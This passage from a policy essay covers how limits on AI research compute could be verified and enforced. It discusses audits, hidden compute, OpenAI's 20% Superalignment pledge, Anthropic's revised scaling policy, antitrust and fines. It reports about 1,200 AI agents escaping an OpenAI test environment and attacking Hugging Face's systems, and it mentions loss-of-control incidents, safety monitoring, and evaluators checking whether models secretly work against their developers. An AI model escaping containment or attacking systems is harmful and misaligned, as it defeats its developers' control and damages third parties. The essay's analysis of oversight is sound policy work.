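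These roles work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, but some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover compute that a company supplies to itself. In that case, the company's records are not independent evidence, so someone else has to check them.

### American rules on cloud customers

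In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the companies would also have had to report those customers' transactions that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would not have covered American developers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending such checks to domestic customers whose compute use reached frontier levels.

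The newest rule is an export control on remote access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued as an interim final rule in November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this at about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take 39 days to reach MIRI's proposed training cap of 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to reach the EU's threshold.

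BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre with poor records could lose its supply of chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), those already providing access above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, which gives them until the middle of February 2027. BIS had already set a similar condition in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screened out unauthorised remote users.

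The November rule mainly concerns who has access to how much computing power, but it doesn't require a data centre to have a licence to provide computing power used only to rank or suggest products and content. To check whether this exemption applies, BIS would have to know what the chips are computing, which billing records don't show. ChinaTalk warns that the exemption could become a large loophole if it is read broadly.

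According to ChinaTalk, the rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and the Commerce Department may not enforce it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and Congress has not passed a bill that would extend the agency's authority. A regulator also can't learn from checks on foreign customers how an American developer divides its compute between research and other work.

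### How a company would prepare a compute disclosure

Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is meant to provide that information. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a developer would first record every job in an internal database, along with its GPU-hours, chip type, time, and the person or access key responsible.

The other details depend on the job. A research entry includes the code and datasets. An inference entry includes the model, the number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and normally a transcript. Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no transcript, so auditors have less information about those customers' jobs.

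The entries also link to one another, because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. The entry for a research job identifies the agent that launched the job and any jobs or agents that the job launched. An auditor can use these links to trace an experiment back to a coding agent, or to compare the totals of related entries. In Larsen and Dean's sample log, a customer's requests and the safeguard that monitored them each total 41 million tokens. If the safeguard's total were much lower, the auditor could ask why.

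The company then converts the GPU-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The obvious ratio compares the chips' peak speeds, but actual performance also depends on the software and the network. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can provide very different amounts of usable compute in different configurations. A new chip might be twice as fast as an H100 at training and three times as fast at inference, so no single ratio would suit both. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios. If a company changes a ratio, it should also recalculate its earlier reports, since otherwise its research share could fall without any change in its work.

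Next, the company classifies each job, using both AI and human reviewers. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that it hasn't started using.

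### Four workloads and one percentage

Suppose a developer has H100s and a newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100s. It records four workloads over two weeks:

| Workload | GPU-hours | Chip | H100-hours | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 200,000 | Newer | 500,000 | Capabilities |
| Serving customers | 250,000 | H100 | 250,000 | External inference |
| Detecting misuse | 50,000 | H100 | 50,000 | Safeguards |
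| AI agents used by staff | 40,000 | Newer | 100,000 | 60% capabilities, 40% safety |
| Idle | 100,000 | H100 | 100,000 | Idle |

The total is 1 million H100-hours. The developer calculates its capabilities share as follows:

capabilities share = (500,000 + 60,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 56%

The published report would also give 25% for customers, 5% for safeguards, 4% for safety research and 10% for idle chips. The same work could produce quite different figures if the developer made other choices:

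| Choice | Capabilities share |
|---|---|
| The method above | 56% |
| Counting a newer chip as 2 H100s | 51% |
| Adding GPU-hours without converting them | 35% |
| Leaving idle chips out of the total | 62% |
| Counting all the staff's agents as capabilities work | 60% |
| Counting a fifth of customer inference, because the developer trains on the results | 61% |

Under a 55% cap, the developer would comply if the newer chip counted as 2 H100s but not if it counted as 2.5. A regulator therefore has to decide the conversion ratios and how to count idle chips before setting the cap.

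The last row of the table matters for real developers too, because they can use customers' conversations to improve their models. In Larsen and Dean's example, inference used this way takes 2% of the developer's compute. Counting it as capabilities work would raise the capabilities share from 64% to 66%.

### What the company would publish

Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks. It would include the percentages, an explanation of how the company and its auditor produced them, the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate and a description of any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

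The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute, so large projects would appear most often. If a fraction f of this compute is in the wrong category, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none of it is:

chance of missing the error = (1 − f)^30

The sample misses miscategorised compute about 4% of the time if it makes up 10% of the total, and 55% of the time if it makes up 2%. Over a year of reports, the company would describe 780 projects, so even the 2% would almost certainly appear. Readers could still find it difficult to recognise the mistake from a short description, so an auditor should read the code for at least some of the sampled projects.

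Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where false statements have legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. Later, the figures could move into financial reports, or a law could directly require companies to publish them. They also expect this to improve checks inside companies, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure the figures were true.

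### Checking that the visible compute was used as claimed

Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must establish both that the compute they can see was used as claimed and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. If the developer in the example had another 500,000 H100-hours of capabilities research missing from its accounts, its true share would be 71%, even if every entry in the log were correct.

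To check the visible compute, an auditor can select entries from the log, read the code and question the people who ran the jobs. The auditor can also compare the log with records that the company keeps for other reasons. Suppose tests show that an H100 produces about 5 million tokens an hour when serving customers. The 250,000 hours in the example should then have produced about 1.25 trillion tokens. If customer records show only 750 billion, about 100,000 H100-hours are unexplained. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as long conversations, which take more compute per token.

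The auditor should also measure idle time directly. If the company labels all unrecorded time as idle, an accidental gap in the log will make research use look too low. Chip activity and power readings would help show whether the machines were really idle.

Researchers are working on stronger technical evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how a data-centre operator could prove to an auditor that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster. The auditor would check that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims were consistent with it. In the example, this method could help confirm that the developer ran the training job it had declared, but someone would still have to classify the job and decide whether it complied with the rules.

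Deliberate deception would make all this harder. Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. What an error figure means depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports a capabilities share of 15%, an error of 3% of total compute could mean the true share was 18%, while an error of 3% of the capabilities figure would put it at only about 15.5%. A regulator would need to know which kind of error an auditor was reporting before deciding how far below the legal limit a company should stay.

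*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, also questions whether checking totals, such as the ratio of training to inference, would be enough. Two developers can report the same ratio while doing very different research. VCAD partly avoids this problem because auditors, though not the public, would see the records behind each total.

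### Looking for compute missing from the account

A log can't show that a company owns no other chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests controlling the movement of AI hardware, changing its design, or both. Tracking existing chips is less technically demanding than redesigning them, because suppliers, transport companies and customers already keep records of them.

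An auditor can start with a simple count:

chips expected = chips at the start + deliveries − chips sold or retired

Suppose a company had 8,000 chips in January, received 3,000 and retired 500. It should have 10,500. If inspectors find 10,200, the company has to explain the other 300, which might be in storage or on their way to a repair centre. Suppliers' sales records are better evidence than the company's own inventory, and cloud providers' bills can confirm how much compute it rents. BIS's new rule will also produce some useful data, because suppliers that rely on an exemption for American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have to report the product, quantity and recipient of their shipments each month.

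Auditors can also check electricity use. Suppose each working chip, including its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.4 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips running for two weeks would use about 4.7 gigawatt-hours. If the site's bill shows 6 gigawatt-hours, the extra 1.3 gigawatt-hours could run roughly 2,750 more chips for the same period. It could also come from hot weather or inefficient cooling, so the auditor would have to visit the site before drawing a conclusion.

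Power bills and inspections help only at sites the auditor knows about. A commenter on an earlier version of the low-trust verification draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that any such scheme needs at least a trusted way to track chips, since governments and companies could otherwise use unknown data centres. The draft's author agrees that the problem is very important but leaves it aside as more political than technical. Whistleblowers could help, because staff who install or use the chips may know about a site that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

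A complete inventory would be useful even if governments decided against a cap on research compute. They might, for example, require companies to wait before using a new model in their own research, as Amodei has proposed. Lifland points out that an auditor would then have to make sure that no internal machine was running the model, and that the company wasn't getting the same help from a model released to outside customers. If developers needed approval before each training run, the auditor would likewise have to know that no run was under way on machines missing from the inventory.

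### Separating safety research from capabilities research

An auditor who can see every job may still not know how to classify it. For example, a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could help engineers detect deception, but it could also help them train a better model. The log can record the code and the amount of compute, but not how much the tool will help with each purpose.

Larsen and Dean would count the tool as capabilities research under their broad definition. They admit many edge cases and allow that non-capabilities research may have minimal effects on capabilities. They think the exact boundary isn't very important if companies can't use the non-capabilities category for work that greatly improves their models. This is reasonable, but auditors would still have to judge how large an effect is, sometimes before the research is finished.

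A broad definition makes a cap stricter but discourages useful safety work. If the error-finding tool counts towards a 15% cap, every hour spent on it leaves one less for other experiments. A company would probably drop the safety project first if the other experiments were more profitable. Casper and colleagues argue that rules for counting compute shouldn't discourage responsible risk management. A rule could avoid this by exempting narrow activities that an auditor can recognise, such as an outside team's safety tests of a finished model.

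A narrower definition might classify work by its main purpose. This would protect more safety research, but auditors would have to judge researchers' intentions, and the same experiment could count differently at two companies. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish safety research avoids some of these judgements.

Reporting mixed research separately and counting it differently for different rules would be better. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its compute for research that is clearly on capabilities, 5% for research that is clearly on safety, and 10% for work that could be either. The regulator could count 60% toward a cap on capabilities research but only 5% toward a minimum for safety research. The developer would then gain nothing by choosing the more convenient label, but it would still have a reason to avoid mixed research, so the exemption for safety tests would remain useful.

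Auditors should also measure how consistently they apply the definition. Two reviewers could classify the same projects without seeing each other's answers, as Khan and a second coder did for the catalogue of overspending. If the reviewers often disagreed, a published share of 56% would be less precise than it looked.

### Keeping research and customer data confidential

The job log would contain valuable research ideas, employees' names and customers' conversations. Most readers need only the totals, but an auditor has to see enough detail to check them. The descriptions of 30 projects could also help a competitor guess what a company was working on, so an auditor could read the full descriptions while the public saw shorter ones. Lifland would ideally make the allocations public but regards the auditor's verification as the essential part.

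The draft on low-trust verification describes a more automated arrangement. Devices would record network traffic, and a separate computing environment would analyse it and release only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed on. The auditor would rely on this environment for an accurate result, and the developer would rely on it to reveal nothing else. The two sides would repeat some of the calculations, compare the results and physically monitor the equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

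Heim and colleagues think cloud providers might eventually use "confidential computing" to let customers prove detailed facts about their work without revealing sensitive data. That needs more research and development. The Institute for Progress recommends running research programmes on AI verification at two American government agencies and building a fully verifiable data centre, where such methods could be tried on real machines.

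For now, a human auditor with access to the logs is the simpler option. The auditor would need strict confidentiality rules and enough independence to report bad news. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, it could apply pressure by threatening to hire someone else. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

### What access auditors have now

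The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to demand information than to monitor a company's compute continuously. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the compute used in training. The European Commission can request this documentation and other information needed to check compliance. If the information isn't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. These powers apply to particular models and don't require a developer to report regularly how it divides all its compute among serving customers, safety research and capabilities research.

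California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require an independent audit of compute use. A company could add compute disclosures to its framework, as Larsen and Dean suggest, without a change in the law.

Embedded evaluators could have much broader access. Amodei's proposal, as Holland & Knight describe it, would give independent organisations such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to giving this access and that Altman had pledged to match it at OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could inspect job logs and talk to researchers every day, which would help with the first of Lifland's two checks.

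The second check requires access beyond the company's offices and computer systems. To confirm that no chips were missing, an evaluator would need purchase contracts, electricity bills and permission to visit data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Evaluators hired to study model safety may also lack experience in auditing hardware. If a company wants its pledge to support a compute limit, the agreement should give evaluators these records and let them publish disagreements with the company's figures. VCAD was still a proposal in November 2026, when Lifland described it as a first step towards pacing.

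## Why announced limits go unenforced

Even when the records are good, a person or company has to act on them to enforce a limit, and may have reasons to allow the excess.

### Sellers that earn from overuse

A company that sells compute by the token or by the hour earns money on every unit a customer uses above their limit. Suppose a customer sets a budget of $1,000, a faulty agent spends $1,400, and half of the seller's revenue is profit. The seller gains $200 by letting the agent exceed the budget. It has a financial reason to stop the agent only if it expects to lose more than $200 through refunds, unpaid bills or customers who leave.

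Providers' behaviour roughly fits this. Extra use on a flat-fee subscription costs the provider money, and Anthropic's subscribers can't exceed their weekly limit without paying. On a pay-per-token account the customer pays for extra use, and OpenAI let customers' budgets become email alerts while it kept enforcing the limits it had set to protect itself. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the extra revenue. It may have wanted to avoid outages, and it restored the hard cap in July 2026 although it still earned money from overuse.

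The conflict would be much larger if governments relied on cloud providers to cut off developers that exceed a compute limit. If a GPU-hour cost $2, a customer renting 10,000 H100s would pay $480,000 a day. A provider that cut this customer off would lose that income, perhaps to a competitor that doesn't check. A regulator could correct this by fining providers more than they earn from compute sold above the limit. But if a developer owns its data centres, there is no separate provider to fine, and the developer would have to stop a run it wants to finish.

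### Half-finished projects

A limit also fails if the people it applies to expect an exception. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, and described it at length in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). Hungary's state-owned firms had budgets, but a firm that lost money could usually expect a subsidy, a tax concession or easier credit. Managers knew this, so they had little reason to control their costs. A soft budget constraint differs from a soft budget in that the limit is officially hard, but people exceed it because they expect to be rescued.

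In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why even a lender who wants to be strict may provide more money. The lender cannot recover what has already been spent, so it compares only the remaining cost with the value of the finished project.

Suppose a research team asks its company for 1,000 GPU-hours but privately expects to need 1,600. The finished project is worth as much to the company as 1,200 GPU-hours, and a half-finished one is worth nothing.

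| Decision | Further cost | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, knowing the true cost | 1,600 | 1,200 | −400 |
| Continue after the first 1,000 hours | 600 | 1,200 | +600 |
| Stop after the first 1,000 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who knew that the project needed 1,600 hours would reject it. Once the team has used 1,000 hours, the same manager does better by granting another 600 than by stopping the project. The team can predict this, so the threat to stop at 1,000 doesn't discourage it from asking for too little at the start.

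Refusing to finish a project can still benefit the company if other teams are watching. Refusal gives up 600 hours, but each project of this kind is a net loss of 400 hours, so refusing is worthwhile if it discourages at least two similar projects. A manager who expects to change jobs next year has less reason to consider those future savings.

Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading lending among many small lenders, so that the original lender can't afford the second stage and a new one has less reason to fund it. A company could similarly make sure that whoever enforces a team's cap has no spare compute to hand out. It could also make unfinished work more valuable. If the half-finished project were worth 700 hours, finishing it would add only 500 hours of value and use 600, so the manager would do better to refuse.

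When the market-research agent reached its cap with nothing written, Avilla faced the same choice on a tiny scale and raised the cap. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often operators give in. A regulator would face far more pressure from a developer whose billion-dollar training run reached a legal cap when it was 90% complete. Requiring approval before a run starts, as MIRI proposes, avoids most of this pressure if the developer's estimate is honest.

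### The 20% pledge

Some promises are too vague to enforce. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The six sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the shortages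 began. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

The team's actual budget was quite hard, because the team asked for exceptions and didn't get them. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue for more compute. The kind of rescue Kornai described tends to go to people with bargaining power, and a safety team may have less than a team with a product to launch.

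One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 1,000 units of work a year. The team could have read the promise in at least three ways:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
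| 1% at first, the rest at the end | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 200 |

A team that received 10 units in the first year would be 190 units short under one reading of OpenAI's promise and exactly on schedule under another. If OpenAI could provide most of the compute at the end, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

Senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later answered that the company would continue to uphold it over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety "across the entire company" (NDTV).

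OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this some support. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" covers much more. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% of the inference compute it was monitoring. Under Altman's wording, the company could perhaps count all of that. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute OpenAI had used so far, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping even the broader promise.

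OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by promising named teams a specific number of GPU-hours each quarter and letting an outside auditor publish the total.

### Rivals that keep going

A developer may also abandon a clear limit because its competitors haven't adopted one. Suppose two developers would each lose $3 billion by pausing for six months, and each pause would reduce the expected harm to each company by $2 billion. A developer that pauses alone loses $1 billion on balance. If both pause, each gains $1 billion. Each may therefore want a joint pause but be unwilling to pause alone.

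Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

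In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't call them safe, but the results weren't enough to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. Anthropic's other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

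According to a passage in the policy quoted by PC Gamer, if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons aren't equally strong. Unclear test results are a reason to write better thresholds or to assume the worst, and Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. They don't explain why a company should continue when it knows it lacks the safeguards. The argument about competitors does, but it was also available in 2023, when Anthropic hoped that other companies and governments would have joined it by the time the later safeguards became necessary.

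According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some decided that such promises from AI companies were worthless. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and regular risk reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Readers can use these to criticise the company, but it no longer has to stop if it misses a goal. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels whose safeguards it might have found impossible to implement, so it never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking the old rule.

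Companies can sometimes pause despite competition. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also acted unilaterally when it decided in November to delay its next main training run, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead can stay ahead after a six-week delay, but not after a year's delay.

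### Agreements between competitors

The rivals could solve this by agreeing on a limit, but American companies that do so risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that they don't consider any benefits. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

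An agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is automatically illegal under antitrust law's per se rule, and a court might see a joint slowdown that way. It would probably be more lenient toward companies that shared the cost of safety research but each set their own timetables. This is a problem for compute limits, because the agreements that would restrain development most directly are also the ones most likely to be illegal. Amodei's suggestions for coordination include limits on training compute, and he has acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

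He published them on 12 September 2026, and the same day Altman and Elon Musk supported his call to slow down. By 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI faced an antitrust lawsuit over subscribers' interests, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit alleges that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. Supporting the same idea in public doesn't prove they made an agreement, but the case shows that companies can face legal costs before they limit anything. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damages.

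AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that the companies want to keep out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

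Other officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet with any leading developer that has a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks.

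Kanter's argument is convincing for shared tests and warnings, but much less so for a compute cap. The 2014 statement covers technical information and doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. In mid-November, lawyers were still debating whether an exemption is needed, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

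Companies would be safer if a government set the limit by law, since they would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

### Rules without staying power or penalties

A limit can go unenforced because a later government cancels it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* notes that the order had also made developers share test results for their most powerful models. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The thresholds in California and the EU are in legislation, which takes longer to repeal.

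Other rules stay in place but carry no penalty for breaking them. According to ynet, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Musk, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities, authorize an internal team to verify its controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process.

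Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the newsletter post *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord's 308 words include no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for a company that ignores it. The post also argues that the companies were already doing most of what it asks. The accord sets no limit on compute, so a company could comply fully and still double its capabilities research.

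The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal models and systems, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. The organisations will study questions such as whether models might secretly work against their developers. None of the assessments ITPro describes covers how OpenAI divides its compute.

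thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, one of the organisations, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Without a penalty, OpenAI can decide for itself how much of the pledge to carry out, and public criticism is the main cost of doing less.

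### How large a fine has to be

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). It explains why a large maximum fine may do little to deter violations if regulators rarely impose it.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine if the developer fails in duties such as assessing the model's risks, but not for using more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model.

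| Gain from breaking the rule | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| €60 million | More than 10% |
| €200 million | More than 33% |
| €500 million | More than 83% |
| €1 billion | Even certainty isn't enough |

The larger gains are plausible. This developer sells about €2.3 billion of services every six weeks. If skipping a risk assessment let it release a model six weeks early, and the new model raised sales by a fifth during those weeks, it would take in an extra €460 million. The expected fine would outweigh that gain only if the chance of the maximum fine were above 77%, or about 38% if only half of the extra revenue was profit. If the Commission usually imposed half the maximum, even a certain fine would be less than €460 million, and the 38% threshold would rise to about 77%.

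The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under this article yet, so developers have no past fines from which to estimate how likely they are to be punished. The absence of fines doesn't show that enforcement has failed, because the Commission has had the power to fine only since August 2026, and an investigation can easily take longer than that.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could matter more than a fine. If a quarter of the example developer's sales were in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it €1.25 billion in sales, more than twice the maximum fine. The civil penalty under California's SB 53 is much smaller, at most $1 million per violation.

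General laws can add to these penalties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said there had been 80 loss-of-control incidents. The FTC is also investigating how several AI companies contain their systems and disclose incidents. These cases could make recklessness expensive, but they concern harm and disclosure, so a developer that exceeded a voluntary compute limit without causing an accident would face no penalty from them.

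### OpenAI's training holds

Voluntary limits do sometimes restrict what a company does. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its own work, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

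OpenAI first paused its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed some code to run under tighter controls, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

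OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, were a second cause of part of the slowdown. On 7 August, the company announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

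OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes the delayed research. Rivals did not pause. Anthropic saw no need to, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI later said that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, the Greek publication InfoCom reported.

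OpenAI kept to these limits despite the competition that Anthropic had cited as a reason to drop its pause commitment. One likely reason is that OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have exposed OpenAI to more lawsuits and investigations. A company that sells tokens risks much less when a customer overspends.

The holds were also easier to carry out than the 20% pledge. OpenAI's managers controlled the machines and could tell whether a run was on or off without first agreeing on how to calculate a percentage. Pausing didn't destroy unfinished work, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later. That removed much of the pressure for an exception that Dewatripont and Maskin described.

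The holds were also short, and OpenAI could end them by improving its security. Anthropic's old commitment could have meant an indefinite pause, because Anthropic might have been unable to provide some of the safeguards.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which decided for itself when it had done enough to restart. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, so the chips may have stayed in use. The holds are therefore good evidence that a developer will stop particular runs for a few weeks after a serious accident, but weak evidence that it would accept less total research compute for a year.

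OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company was still pausing internal training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These measures were therefore not a one-time reaction to the July attack. METR, one of the four outside organisations, is now assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With access to the machines' records, it could also confirm whether a future hold had stopped that run.
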